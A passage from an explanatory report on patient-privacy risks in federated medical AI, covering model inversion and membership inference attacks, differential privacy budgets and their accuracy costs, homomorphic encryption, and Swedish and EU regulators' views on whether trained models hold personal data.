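An insider who alters the model is more dangerous, as MedLeak showed, though hospitals that inspect incoming models have a good chance of noticing the change. Bottomly and colleagues describe an attack that is harder to notice. The person who designs the shared model could choose a large language model that memorises training text, then prompt it later to recover passages, without needing access to the server or to any single update.

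Bottomly and colleagues consider a malicious individual at a medical centre unlikely and worry more about external partner organisations. They are security and data staff at Oregon Health & Science University and engineers at NVIDIA, and they give no incident figures to support this judgement. They recommend vetting the people in the two most powerful administrative roles whenever a project uses sensitive data. If the model is also high-risk, they would require encrypted updates, added noise or both.

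A partner hospital learns most in a federation of two, where each site can work out the other's update. Small federations are common among early deployments. FLIP's run and the live training run in BloodCounts! each had two sites. *A sandbox study proposal for private and distributed health data analysis* (Brannvall, Svensson and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2022 Sweden's privacy regulator examined a pilot between two healthcare providers that wanted to predict readmissions for heart failure. Partner hospitals are therefore a realistic concern when a network is starting up.

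Brannvall and colleagues are planning a larger Swedish platform. They assume that one region's partial result may identify patients if it is based on few people, even when the national total does not. They propose secure aggregation to hide the partial results, and will use only synthetic data until it is clear who is legally responsible.

### Intruders and software suppliers can skip inversion

An intruder who takes over the server may be able to read the scans themselves, not just the model updates. In August 2026, developers published a security warning about the federated learning component of MONAI, a toolkit for medical imaging AI. Garcia-Dias and colleagues explain that the component accepts instructions to load any code, so a compromised server can run programs on a hospital's computer. Six federated learning systems can use this component, including NVIDIA FLARE and Flower. Secure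 aggregation and noise would not prevent this, because both protect updates and the intruder would read the scans before training.

Such flaws are harder to fix in unmaintained software. Garcia-Dias and colleagues judged that four of the eight general systems they examined were no longer viable as open-source projects. OpenFL's developers have announced that they will archive it, and Substra's last release was in October 2024. Both let hospitals check a model before training, which is one of the better defences against a malicious server. The code for the program behind FeTS, the largest federation in the table, has not changed since October 2023.

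A dishonest software supplier is in an even stronger position, because hospitals choose to install its code. On FLIP, researchers upload training programs that run inside each hospital and read the selected patients' images. The platform scans uploads for vulnerabilities, but a scan for known flaws could miss a program that hides images in an ordinary-looking model, as in the compression attack by Li and colleagues.

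Reviewing the code is the obvious protection, but it takes a lot of work. Bottomly and colleagues describe a conflict over whether the lead site may send its own code. Administrators at other sites see this as a threat to their data, but without it, every correction has to wait until staff at each hospital install it. The Nordic-Baltic partners found that each training job needs someone at every site who thoroughly understands the code, and that the right expertise was not always available. Fed-BioMed, another platform, lets hospitals approve training code individually, but this feature is off by default.

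### Attackers who have only the model

The last two kinds of attacker don't depend on federated training, so they are the most numerous. A user who can only send queries must go through an account or service that can log and limit them. Someone who downloads the model can run millions of queries unseen, study its parameters and train reference models for comparison. Both usually need to start from a patient's record, unless the model is an image generator that reproduces its training scans.

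Device makers face a variant of this problem because a wearable that runs its model on the device gives every buyer a copy, which a determined one may be able to extract. If the maker also trains the model on users' devices, its server receives updates that each come from one wearer. Some designs first send these updates to a gateway that combines those from nearby devices. An intruder at the gateway would see them before they mix with thousands of others. Alhawas and Rassam warn that security varies widely among edge devices and the servers that support them. But many wearables already upload their readings to the maker's cloud, where a dishonest employee would look instead of inverting the model. Inversion therefore matters only for products that promise to keep the readings on the device.

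### Easier routes to the same data

Ordinary breaches expose far more people than any inversion experiment. In February 2024, criminals attacked Change Healthcare, a US medical claims processor. Its parent company told Congress that the attackers had used stolen credentials on a remote-access portal without multifactor authentication. The breach affected about 190 million people. MedLeak recovered at most a few hundred scans from a simulated round, none with a name attached.

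Attackers can get some scans from servers left open to the internet, without breaking in or inverting a model. In December 2023, the German security firm Aplite reported that it had found about 3,800 open imaging servers in more than 110 countries, exposing the data of about 16 million patients. Many of the records included names and addresses. The number of open servers will have changed since then.

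Joining a federation can also create a new target for ordinary attackers. When a hospital approves a project on FLIP, its node copies the selected scans from the hospital's archive into a separate local database for training. Someone who breaks into that node gets the scans themselves. Hospitals should therefore spend on protecting the node and its logins before defending against sophisticated attacks on the model updates.

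### Has anyone inverted a medical model outside research?

Accounts of medical federations contain no confirmed case of someone using model inversion to obtain real patients' data. Bottomly and colleagues list it as a risk, as do Peltonen and Chomutare, but neither paper reports an incident. Garcia-Dias and colleagues compared 26 other platforms and mention the MONAI warning, but no attack. None of these researchers were looking for incidents, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that none has occurred.

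A model inversion attack could also go unnoticed. Ransomware criminals make themselves known because they want payment, and stolen databases appear for sale. Someone who inverts a copied update or a downloaded model works on their own computer, so the inversion leaves nothing in the hospital's logs. The hospital would learn of it only if the attacker published the results or someone traced their use back to the attack.

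### Where the comparison can mislead

Comparing numbers of records makes sense for criminals who want data in bulk. An employer, a journalist or a former partner may care about only one patient, whose records may not be in any leaked database. Learning that the patient took part in a study of addiction treatment could be enough for such an attacker, and a published model may be the only source the attacker can access.

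An attacker who saves a copy of a released model or an update can also try again later, when new attacks may succeed where today's fail. A hospital can close an exposed server and replace stolen passwords, but it cannot recall that copy.

Break-ins are also getting cheaper. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that AI systems can now break into test networks at low cost, though a well-monitored hospital would probably be harder to attack. Cheaper break-ins make the takeover of a federated learning server more plausible, particularly if it runs unmaintained software. They also make it easier to reach the hospital's own archive, where an attacker could copy images without model inversion.

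## Which protections work, and what do they cost in accuracy?

Differential privacy, which adds random noise during training, limits what anyone can learn about a patient from a model, even after the model leaves the hospital. The noise can remove anywhere from almost none to most of a model's diagnostic value, depending on the strength of the privacy guarantee, the amount of data and the starting model. Homomorphic encryption lets a server add up model updates that it can't read. It takes extra computing time and barely reduces accuracy, but it doesn't protect the finished model.

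### What the guarantee promises

Suppose a hospital trains a pneumonia model twice, once with a certain patient's X-ray and once without it. Because training includes random noise, each run could produce many different models. Differential privacy requires that both runs have nearly the same chance of producing any given one. Formally, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible models,

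Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

M is the training procedure and ε is the privacy budget. δ is a small allowance for cases where the ε limit fails, and developers usually set it below one divided by the number of records. If δ is zero, the guarantee is called pure differential privacy.

A privacy budget (ε) of 8 guarantees almost no protection against an attacker trying to tell whether a patient was in the training data. If the attacker starts out thinking it equally likely that the patient was or wasn't, the odds are 1 to 1. After the attacker sees the model, the odds can rise to at most e^8 to 1, or about 2,981 to 1, a probability of 99.97%.

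The same privacy budget can still make a successful reconstruction unlikely. If an attacker without the model would guess a patient's scan correctly once in a million tries, access to the model can raise that chance to at most 2,981 in a million, or about 0.3%.

| Budget (ε) | Largest change in any probability | A 50% guess about membership can rise to | A one-in-a-million guess at an image can rise to |
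|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% | 0.0003% |
| 3 | 20 times | 95% | 0.002% |
| 8 | 2,981 times | 99.97% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 22,026 times | 99.995% | 2.2% |

The limit on reconstruction depends on what counts as success. If a blurred chest is close enough, and an average X-ray meets that standard once in 1,000 tries, multiplying that chance by 2,981 gives a limit above 100%, so the guarantee rules nothing out. The guarantee is equally weak for yes-or-no facts, such as whether the patient has a certain disease.

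These figures are ceilings for an attacker who knows every other record in the dataset. Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy*, calculate lower ceilings from the full trade-off between an attacker's false alarms and misses, which ε and δ summarise only roughly. For the 2020 US census, released with a budget of 10.6, the standard analysis implies that an attacker's success in guessing a personal attribute could rise by more than 99 percentage points. Their calculation gives a ceiling of 52 points, and less than 0.001 points for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. The tighter calculation lets developers add about 20% less noise for the same risk, which raised accuracy from 52% to 70% in one text-classification test.

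In tests, attacks often succeed even less. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2025) reports that four membership attacks on models trained on everyday photographs performed close to random guessing, even at a privacy budget of 8. But those results are averages, and Knolle and colleagues found that averages can hide a small group of highly exposed patients.

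### Clipping and noise

Developers usually apply differential privacy by changing each training step:

1. Compute a separate gradient for each record in the batch.
2. Shorten any gradient longer than a fixed length C to that length. With C = 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
3. Combine the gradients and add random noise in proportion to C.
4. Record how much of the privacy budget the step used, and stop when the total reaches the limit.

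Clipping limits how much any one patient, however unusual, can change the model, and the noise hides the change that remains. The same noise reduces accuracy less in a large dataset because more patients contribute to each training step.

Batch normalisation doesn't work with this method because it mixes the records in a batch, so developers replace it or keep its averages fixed. Fixed averages make gradient inversion easier, so a team that fixes them but leaves out the noise increases the risk to its patients.

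Differential privacy guarantees often apply to each image rather than to each patient. Under pure differential privacy, a privacy budget of 1 per image could add up to 18 for a woman who contributed 18 mammograms.

### Budgets in the billions

To keep their models accurate, some developers accept privacy budgets far too large to hide whether a record was in the training data. Ziller, Mueller and colleagues (2024), in *Reconciling privacy and accuracy in AI for medical imaging*, tested this approach on three public datasets: RadImageNet, a large collection of radiology images; HAM10000, with 10,015 skin images; and MSD Liver, a small set of liver scans. They measured accuracy on the first two with the Matthews correlation coefficient, where 0% is guessing and 100% is perfect, and on the liver scans with the Dice score, which measures the overlap between the model's outline and the correct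 one.

| Task | No privacy | ε = 1 | ε = 8 | Medium budget | Very large budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RadImageNet, diagnosis | 71.8% | 65.0% | 68.8% | 70.0% (ε = 32) | 70.8% (ε = 10¹²) |
| HAM10000, need for immediate treatment | 51.7% | 15.6% | 37.5% | 42.8% (ε = 20) | 52.0% (ε = 10⁹) |
| MSD Liver, outline of the liver | 91.6% | 42.8% | 74.7% | 79.1% (ε = 20) | 91.2% (ε = 10⁹) |
| MSD Liver, outline of the tumour | 28.4% | 1.0% | 3.0% | 5.6% (ε = 20) | 29.7% (ε = 10⁹) |

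The strict privacy budgets reduced accuracy only slightly on the large dataset but ruined the models trained on the small ones. With a budget of a billion, there was no statistically significant loss of accuracy on either small dataset.

The researchers then attacked the training as a malicious server would. Their server added a layer in front of the network and set the batch size to one, so that it could compute each image by simple division. The server recovered every image when training used no noise, but none with noise at any privacy budget in the table, counting an image as recovered if its SSIM was above 0.8. The protection began to fail at a budget of 10¹⁵, where the server recovered 39% of the liver images with an SSIM of at least 0.9.

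A rough calculation shows why so little noise is enough. On the skin images, the budget of a billion corresponded to noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 × C on every gradient entry. If a gradient of length C has one entry for each of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 × 224 X-ray, a typical entry is C / 224, or about 0.0045 × C. The noise is more than four times larger, so dividing one entry by another gives mostly noise. But an attacker who already has the image can look for its expected pattern across all the entries at once. That combined signal has a strength of C, 50 times the noise, so the patient's membership in the training data is obvious.

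The calculation covers a single update. A server that collected the same patient's gradients over many rounds could average out some of the noise.

### Is it negligent to train without it?

Ziller and colleagues conclude that training medical models on sensitive data without any differential privacy is "negligent". Moritz Knolle told Physics World (2026) that hospitals and clinics have not widely adopted such tools.

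The experiment supports a narrower claim, that a tiny amount of noise defeats the known attack with almost no loss of accuracy when a server can alter the model and nobody checks it. The noise adds less protection where hospitals inspect the model and use ordinary batches. When the server kept the real batch size of 3,328 on RadImageNet, it recovered fewer than 5% of the images even without noise.

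The attack's failure also doesn't show that these budgets would protect against a stronger one. At the very large budgets, the theoretical limit on reconstruction by a worst-case attacker was 100% on all three datasets, and Ziller and colleagues warn that future attacks could come closer to that limit.

Cairney-Leeming, Bombari and Mondelli (2026) prove in *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy* that accurate reconstruction is impossible when the privacy budget is far below the number of independent values in a record. They also show an attack that works when the budget is far above that number. They measure the budget on a different scale from ε, where about 1 corresponds to an ε of 8, but the two scales nearly agree at very large values. A 224 × 224 greyscale X-ray has about 50,000 pixels, so a budget of a billion is roughly 20,000 times the pixel count, which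 is too large to rule out reconstruction.

If images vary in only a few ways, the limit falls to the number of those ways. Chest X-rays look so alike that their limit is probably well below 50,000. However, Cairney-Leeming and colleagues demonstrated the attack only on linear regression, with an attacker who knew every other training record. Inverting a deep network without that knowledge should be harder.

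The larger problem with very large privacy budgets is that they can leave patients exposed to membership inference. Ziller and colleagues described membership inference by an attacker who already has the record as "arguably of very low practical relevance". Two of them, Daniel Rückert and Georgios Kaissis, later co-wrote the study by Knolle and colleagues, which found that risk to be high for some patients. A hospital could follow the 2024 advice by training a model on addiction patients with a budget of a billion, and someone could still confirm that a former partner was among those patients. Some noise is better than none, but a hospital with a sensitive dataset needs a budget small enough to limit membership inference.

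### Thirty-six simulated sites

Ziegler, Pfitzner and colleagues (2022), in *Defending against Reconstruction Attacks through Differentially Private Federated Learning*, tested moderate privacy budgets against an honest-but-curious server. They divided two public chest X-ray collections among 36 simulated sites. Five sites had large shares, and the other 31 had between 1 and 350 training images each. The sites trained two networks, pretrained on everyday photographs, to tell whether an X-ray showed any abnormality. The researchers kept the batch normalisation averages fixed so that they could track the budget.

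Without noise, gradient matching recovered at least one recognisable X-ray from every batch attacked at the small sites, including a batch of ten images. By contrast, Hatamizadeh and colleagues found no leakage from batches of eight at simulated sites that updated their averages.

With noise, the attack failed at every privacy budget from 1 to 10. The researchers also used a program that predicts a patient's sex from an X-ray. Its AUC was 0.71 on 35 original images. On copies rebuilt from ResNet50 updates, its AUC was 0.69 without noise and 0.49, no better than guessing, with noise at a budget of 10. On copies rebuilt from DenseNet121 updates, it fell from 0.56 to 0.47. The average error in predicting age rose from about 15 years to 19.

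The guarantee alone does not explain the result for sex, because at a budget of 10, a 50% guess could in theory rise to 99.995%. The experiment shows only that this attack, which started from random noise and had no learned prior, recovered nothing useful. A server with a good image generator might do better.

The cost in accuracy depended heavily on the network. The table gives the average AUC over the sites' test images.

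| Privacy budget (ε) | DenseNet121 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 0.935 | 0.938 |
| 10 | 0.925 | 0.861 |
| 6 | 0.937 | 0.764 |
| 3 | 0.854 | 0.711 |
| 1 | 0.800 | 0.622 |

On average, DenseNet121 appears to lose no accuracy at a privacy budget of 6, but that average includes many sites with only a few test images. At the five large sites, its AUC fell by 0.03 at budgets of 10 and 6, and by 0.06 at 3. The privacy guarantee was also weak for the smallest sites, because the researchers allowed a δ of up to 1%.

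### How pretraining reduces the cost

A model that already recognises X-rays has less to learn from the private data, so noise reduces its accuracy less. Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues (2026), in *The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off*, measured this on 591,884 chest X-rays from five datasets. They trained the same network from five starting points to detect five findings. The table shows the average AUC across the datasets.

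| Starting point | No privacy | ε ≤ 9 | ε ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random parameters | 0.639 | 0.529 | 0.521 |
| Everyday photographs with labels | 0.846 | 0.726 | 0.668 |
| Everyday photographs without labels | 0.857 | 0.754 | 0.732 |
| Chest X-rays, trained without privacy | 0.871 | 0.830 | 0.821 |
| Chest X-rays, trained with differential privacy | 0.844 | 0.779 | 0.772 |

For a model first trained on chest X-rays, tightening the privacy budget from 9 to 1 reduced performance by only 0.009. A hospital with such a model has little reason to choose the looser guarantee.

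But the pretraining X-rays also come from patients. They are from MIMIC-CXR, and Knolle and colleagues attacked a published model trained on that collection. Ziller and colleagues trained all their models from scratch partly to avoid this problem. Protecting the pretraining patients as well lowered the AUC by about 0.05 at the strictest privacy budget, but the result was still better than pretraining on photographs.

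Kaissis said in TUM's announcement that the small changes made by differential privacy do not affect the model's calculations, which is close to true for the skin images at a privacy budget of a billion. At budgets that limit membership inference, even the best starting point in the table lost 0.04 to 0.05.

### Which patients lose accuracy?

Accuracy can fall more for some patients than for others. Clipping limits the influence of unusual patients, the ones a model most needs to learn from. *Differential privacy for medical deep learning*, a review, warns that noise may harm under-represented groups more and reinforce existing inequities in healthcare.

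*Preserving fairness and diagnostic accuracy in private large-scale AI models* (Tayebi Arasteh, Ziller and colleagues, 2024) tested how privacy protection affects diagnostic accuracy on 193,311 chest X-rays from a German university hospital. The network was pretrained on other chest X-rays and then trained to detect eight findings.

| Patients | AUC, no privacy | ε = 7.89 | ε = 0.29 |
|---|---|---|---|
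| All | 0.897 | 0.874 | 0.831 |
| Men | 0.895 | 0.871 | 0.827 |
| Women | 0.901 | 0.877 | 0.839 |
| Under 30 | 0.916 | 0.897 | 0.865 |
| 80 and over | 0.882 | 0.855 | 0.813 |

The researchers conclude that private training largely does not amplify discrimination. The gap between men and women stayed small, but the gap between the youngest and oldest patients grew from 0.035 to 0.052.

Group size doesn't explain the differences between age groups, because the model did best on patients under 30, the smallest group. The researchers suggest that young patients' X-rays are easier to read, since these patients have fewer other illnesses and can hold still and breathe in when asked. The same pattern appeared across diagnoses. At a privacy budget of 7.89, the AUC fell by 0.038 for congestion, one of the harder findings, and by 0.016 for fluid around the right lung. The loss had almost no relation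 to how common a finding was.

They also trained a network from scratch on 1,625 abdominal CT scans to detect pancreatic cancer. Its AUC fell from 0.997 without privacy protection to 0.993 at a privacy budget of 8 and 0.956 at about 1. At the strictest budgets, the network began to perform worse on older patients than on younger ones.

In the 2026 comparison, pretraining on chest X-rays also gave the best result for the worst-off group by age and sex. Neither study compared patients by race or insurance, where Knolle and colleagues found large differences in privacy risk. Patients in the higher-risk groups may benefit most from noise, but these studies do not show how much accuracy they would lose.

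### Encryption on Swedish patient data

Homomorphic encryption allows arithmetic on encrypted numbers. If hospital A encrypts +0.10 and hospital B encrypts −0.02, the server can add the encrypted values to get an encrypted 0.08 without learning any of the three numbers. The hospitals hold the key and decrypt the result. Secure aggregation, by contrast, lets the server see the sum.

*Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Differential Privacy and Homomorphic Encryption* (Sharma, Pajula and colleagues, 2026) compared the two protections on Swedish national health records. The researchers predicted which of 660,427 people would have a heart attack or heart failure within four years, using ten facts such as age, sex, diabetes and medication. They divided the records by county among four computers, two of them run elsewhere by technology companies. The experiment therefore ran over real internet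 connections, but the records had come from one central dataset. Both models were tiny, a logistic regression with 11 parameters and a neural network with 66.

| Method | Neural network: AUC / cases found | Logistic regression: AUC / cases found |
|---|---|---|
| All data in one place | 0.672 / 17% | 0.670 / 21% |
| Federated, no added protection | 0.680 / 18% | 0.663 / 20% |
| Federated, homomorphic encryption | 0.686 / 19% | 0.664 / 21% |
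| Federated, differential privacy | 0.657 / 8% | 0.623 / 2% |

Encryption did not reduce accuracy. Differential privacy lowered the AUC only moderately, but the share of future cases found fell by more than half for the neural network and by about nine tenths for logistic regression. This may partly be because risk scores shifted below the cut-off, since logistic regression also raised fewer false alarms. A new cut-off might recover some of the missed cases.

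Both protections increased the neural network's training time from about 10.5 hours to more than 17, while logistic regression took about 19 minutes in every version. Encrypted updates were 1.8 kilobytes for logistic regression and 5.4 megabytes for the neural network. The neural network had only six times as many parameters, which can't explain updates 3,000 times larger, so these figures are a poor guide to the overhead for an imaging network with millions of parameters.

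Sharma and colleagues consider encryption the better choice for their application. In an earlier Swedish experiment, reported in *Can the use of privacy enhancing technologies enable federated learning*, Brännvall, Linge and Östman (2023) also found encryption promising, but their results for differential privacy were inconclusive.

The accuracy comparison favours encryption partly because the two methods protect against different risks. Encryption hides updates from the server, but the hospitals decrypt the final model, which still contains whatever it learned about individual patients.

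The differential privacy settings are also hard to interpret. Each site applied a noise filter in every round, with a budget of 1 for the neural network and 10,000 for logistic regression. If each round used up a budget of 1, the total over 250 rounds could reach 250 by simple addition. A budget of 10,000 does not usefully limit membership inference, yet logistic regression lost the most accuracy. The results are therefore better evidence about this filter on very small models than about differential privacy in general. *Federated learning for privacy-preserving ophthalmic artificial intelligence*, a 2026 review, recommends reporting the budget and the loss of performance together.

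### Noise aimed at exposed parts of a scan

Ordinary differential privacy adds noise to every part of an update, including parts that reveal little. Some researchers try to save accuracy by adding noise only where an attacker would succeed. *Shadow defense against gradient inversion attack in federated learning* describes how a site can find those places by attacking itself:

1. The site trains an image generator, the "shadow model", to rebuild its scans as an attacker would.
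2. It compares the rebuilt scans with the originals and assigns more noise to the areas that came out most accurately.
3. It reduces the noise in areas that matter most for the diagnosis.
4. It adds the noise to the scans and trains the real model on the altered copies.

The developers used the same nine-site design as Hatamizadeh and colleagues. On chest X-rays, the model's F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, fell from 0.978 to 0.967, and the SSIM of the attacker's reconstructions fell from 0.486 to 0.286. Differential privacy did worse in their comparison, lowering F1 to 0.860 and SSIM only to 0.464.

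That comparison probably understates what differential privacy did. The attacker used an image generator, and eight of the nine sites had leaked nothing recognisable in the original study. Much of the 0.486 score may therefore come from the generic chest that the generator supplies, which noise in the update can't remove. In that study, an average chest X-ray scored 0.37 against the one leaking patient. A score as low as 0.286 may mean that the defence disrupted the attack so much that the attacker would have done better by ignoring the update.

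The shadow defence also has no formal guarantee. It protects against attackers who behave like the shadow model, and someone who knows how it places the noise could design an attack around it. Each site has to run an image generator during training, which a small clinic may not have the hardware for.

### Matching the protection to the leak

A protection can fail simply because it covers the wrong place.

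| Protection | Updates in transit | The server's view | The finished model | Cost in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary encrypted connection | Protected | Not protected | Not protected | None |
| Secure aggregation | Protected | Hides each site's update, but a malicious server can get around it | Not protected | Almost none |
| Homomorphic encryption | Protected | Protected, unless a site shares the key | Not protected | Almost none, but more computing and larger messages |
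| Differential privacy, noise added by each site | Limited by the budget | Limited by the budget | Limited by the budget | From negligible to severe |
| Differential privacy, noise added by the server | Not protected | Not protected | Limited by the budget | Usually lower than with noise from each site |
| Targeted noise, such as the shadow defence | Reduced in tests, no guarantee | Reduced in tests, no guarantee | No guarantee | About 0.01 in F1 in its developers' tests |

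A network that keeps its model inside the member hospitals can reasonably start with encryption or secure aggregation, plus checks on the models that the server sends. If it plans to publish or sell the model, it also needs differential privacy during training, because encryption no longer protects the model once users can run it. Starting from a model pretrained on similar scans reduces the accuracy lost under a strict privacy budget. The hospitals should set that budget per patient and test the model on each patient group before release.

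## What have regulators said?

European and American regulators accept that a trained model can reveal information about the people in its training data. They have not settled how likely this must be before data protection law applies to the model itself. The laws that bind hospitals and device makers do not name model inversion. The term appears in opinions, guidance and drafts, which show how an authority interprets the law but create no new duties.

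### The Swedish heart-failure pilot

Region Halland, which runs public health care in part of western Sweden, and Sahlgrenska University Hospital in Gothenburg wanted to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital within 30 days of going home. In 2022 they planned to use federated learning to train one model on both organisations' patient data, with support from AI Sweden, the national centre for applied AI. They used no real patient data during the project.

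The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection (IMY) chose the plan for its first regulatory sandbox, in which a regulator advises a project at an early stage. About 15 people from the four organisations took part in workshops from September to December 2022. *Federerad maskininlärning mellan två vårdgivare* (IMY, 2023), the resulting report, gives advice on three legal questions and is not an enforcement decision.

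IMY first concluded that it appeared lawful for each hospital to train the model on its own patients' data. Swedish law lets care providers use patient data to improve the quality of care. IMY read that purpose as including AI, although the lawmakers who described such work in the 1990s did not have AI in mind.

The second question was whether exchanging models would disclose patients' data to the other hospital. IMY considered two attacks that need only the global model and the attacker's own training data, both of which each hospital would have.

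For membership inference, the attacking hospital would proceed as follows:

1. It feeds its own patients and some invented ones into the global model and records the predictions.
2. It trains a second model to tell from the predictions which patients were in the training data.
3. It applies the second model to further invented patients who resemble real ones.
4. It removes its own patients from those flagged and assumes that the rest were probably treated at the other hospital.

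This works only if the two hospitals' patients are broadly alike, for example in age and length of stay.

IMY describes a model inversion attack in which the attacker starts with a randomly chosen patient and changes that patient's values step by step until the predicted chance of readmission approaches 100%. IMY says a patient with such a score was probably in the training data.

The hospitals estimated that an attacker would need specialist knowledge, intent and a couple of weeks' work, and might still fail. IMY concluded that obtaining the other hospital's data in this way would be "possible, albeit cumbersome", so the hospitals would be disclosing personal data to each other when they combined their models.

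The description of model inversion is weaker evidence of a leak than the legal conclusion suggests. A score near 100% is a prediction that the patient will return, and it doesn't show that the patient was in the training data. A model that has learned that older patients with long stays often come back could give a high score to a 95-year-old who stayed for 40 days, even if neither hospital ever treated such a person. Critics found the same confusion between a general pattern and a leak of patient data in the warfarin study. The membership attack is closer to a test of leakage, but IMY relied on the hospitals' account of how it would work and gave no success rate.

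IMY is also more cautious in its detailed assessment than in its summary. In the assessment, it writes that disclosure "cannot be ruled out", which is a much weaker claim than that an attack succeeds. The weaker claim may be enough for a regulator deciding whether secret patient data might leave a hospital.

IMY said its finding applies to this project's set-up, not to every form of federated learning. It did not examine whether a simpler model, less training, better security or differential privacy would have changed the result, but named all of these as subjects for further work. It also did not address how the hospitals would inform patients and keep the amount of data to a minimum.

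The third question was whether the law would allow the disclosure. Both organisations are public authorities, and Swedish authorities can request information from each other unless it is secret, as patient data generally are. IMY did not assess whether any exception to secrecy applied, so it neither prohibited nor approved the disclosure.

### What became of the project

AI Sweden's project page, *Regulatory Pilot Testbed*, ends with the publication of IMY's report. The project was probably the healthcare pilot whose lost extension prompted the study by Valadi and colleagues. But the attacks in IMY's report target the finished global model, not one hospital's update, so the study's evidence on gradient inversion would not fully answer IMY's concern.

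Although homomorphic encryption reduced accuracy only slightly in the later Swedish comparison, it would not address IMY's objection either, because the hospitals would still hold a readable model. Secure aggregation gives little protection with only two sites. Of the measures IMY listed, differential privacy addresses the objection most directly.

Brannvall and colleagues say that, on their planned platform, even the masked partial results that regions exchange may count as encrypted personal data. They ask for guidelines on this.

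In June 2026 a government inquiry, Utredningen om integritetsfrämjande teknik i förvaltningen, discussed the pilot in its report *En stärkt förmåga till modern datadelning* (SOU 2026:44). The inquiry examined how public bodies could share data with better privacy protection. Its proposals are not law. It noted that the pilot did not test other protections alongside federated learning, and that doing so might have changed IMY's conclusions. It also found that there is usually no information on whether trials of this kind continued.

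The inquiry presents federated learning as a way to share less data, not as a guarantee that none is shared. It says that developers of AI models in general can rarely rule out that a model retains personal data, so federated learning should be combined with other protections. It sees no major technical obstacle to using the method and expects its use to grow.

Its funding proposals prioritize other techniques. The Swedish Tax Agency would build a shared service for secure multi-party computation, which uses cryptographic methods to let several parties calculate a joint result without showing each other their data. The National Board of Health and Welfare would explore differential privacy in health care, partly to learn which privacy budgets are acceptable.

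None of this would remove the legal obstacle the two hospitals met. According to the inquiry, a protective technique does not give an authority the right to share data. If the recipient can identify people from what it receives, the sender needs a legal basis and must comply with secrecy law. Since December 2025, Swedish authorities have had a broader exception to secrecy, but it covers purposes such as stopping crime and wrongful payments, not training a readmission model.

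Norway's data protection authority took a more relaxed view in a 2022 sandbox project on a plan for banks to train a shared model to combat money laundering. The banks would train the model one after another and check for leaks after each turn. According to the Swedish inquiry's summary, the Norwegian authority judged the risk of recreating personal data from the models to be low, but hard to assess because the technology was new. IMY, unlike the Norwegian authority, treated similar uncertainty as a reason to assume disclosure.

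### When is a model anonymous?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, covers information about an identified or identifiable person but not anonymous information. A hospital can therefore publish an anonymous trained model without applying the GDPR to it. If the model is not anonymous, the hospital needs a legal basis for sharing it, and patients keep their rights over the data in the model.

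National authorities disagreed about which models store personal data. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that large language models do not. The Irish authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national authorities, for a common position. The Board answered in December with *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024).

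The Board rejected the idea that models trained on personal data are always anonymous. It left the decision to national authorities, case by case. A model is anonymous only if both of the following are insignificantly likely for every person in the training data:

- someone extracts that person's data directly from the model;
- someone obtains that person's data by querying the model, deliberately or by accident.

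An authority must consider what the GDPR's preamble calls "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the developer or anyone else. The EDPB lists the relevant factors: the training data and method, who can access the model, what other information an attacker could obtain, the cost and time involved, and the available technology. A model open only to a hospital's employees may therefore need less testing than one that anyone can download.

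The Board gives no number for "insignificant", but it requires the likelihood to be insignificant for "any data subject". In medicine, the legal answer therefore depends on the small, highly exposed group of patients that Knolle and colleagues found. A developer who reports only an average risk would miss them.

An authority could decide that strangers are unlikely to carry out membership inference, because it usually requires the patient's own record. That argument is weaker when the attacker is a partner hospital or a former employer. It does not apply to image generators that copy their training scans, where the remaining question is whether anyone could link a scan to a name.

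The Board says that successful testing against known attacks is evidence only of resistance to those attacks. The attacks it lists for testing include model inversion, membership inference and reconstruction. It suggests that authorities ask for the ratio of training data to model parameters, measurements of the risk of re-identification, and reports on who tested the model and how. If the developer's documents do not show that its measures were effective, the authority may find that the developer breached its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has attacked the model.

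The opinion matters to hospitals that buy models as well as to those that build them. If a model still contains personal data, the hospital buying it should check that the developer trained it lawfully, and should check more closely when the hospital's own use creates greater risks. If the model is truly anonymous, unlawful training does not by itself make later use of it unlawful.

### What the opinion leaves out

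The Board did not analyse the special categories of data that the GDPR protects most strictly, which include health and genetic data. It only noted that the GDPR forbids processing them unless an exception applies, and that, according to the EU's Court of Justice, one sensitive item can bring a whole dataset under the ban if a company collected the data together and cannot separate the items.

Much of the opinion concerns "legitimate interests", a legal basis that public authorities cannot use for their official tasks. A public hospital can still use the opinion's test for anonymity, but it needs a different legal basis for training. In the Swedish pilot, IMY relied on the public interest and on the GDPR's exception for providing health care.

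The Board has since drafted *Guidelines 1/2026*, on personal data in scientific research. According to the Swedish inquiry, the draft treats privacy-enhancing technology, such as homomorphic encryption and synthetic data, as a possible safeguard. The inquiry found no general guidelines on how to test whether data can resist re-identification. It warns that this uncertainty leads organisations to remove more information than necessary, or not to share data at all.

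### Identifiable to whom?

Under the case law of the EU's Court of Justice, whether data is personal depends on who holds it. In *Breyer* (2016), a case about the IP addresses of website visitors, the court held that a means of identification is not reasonably likely to be used if the law prohibits it or if it would take disproportionate time, cost and labour. The court still rejected the German government's argument that the addresses were anonymous in its hands, because after a cyberattack the government could lawfully obtain the information needed to identify visitors through the authorities.

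In September 2025, the EU Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB*, a case about an EU banking agency that had sent coded comments from shareholders and creditors to a consulting firm. It held that coded data are not always personal data for a recipient who cannot reasonably trace them to individuals, even though the sender can.

Under the ruling, a model trained through federated learning could have a different legal status depending on who holds it. A neighbouring hospital that treats some of the same patients has records to compare with the model's behaviour, while a software company abroad may have none. This argument would be harder to make for a publicly available model, because some of the people who download it may know a patient. The Court has not decided a case about a trained model, so this is an inference from its reasoning.

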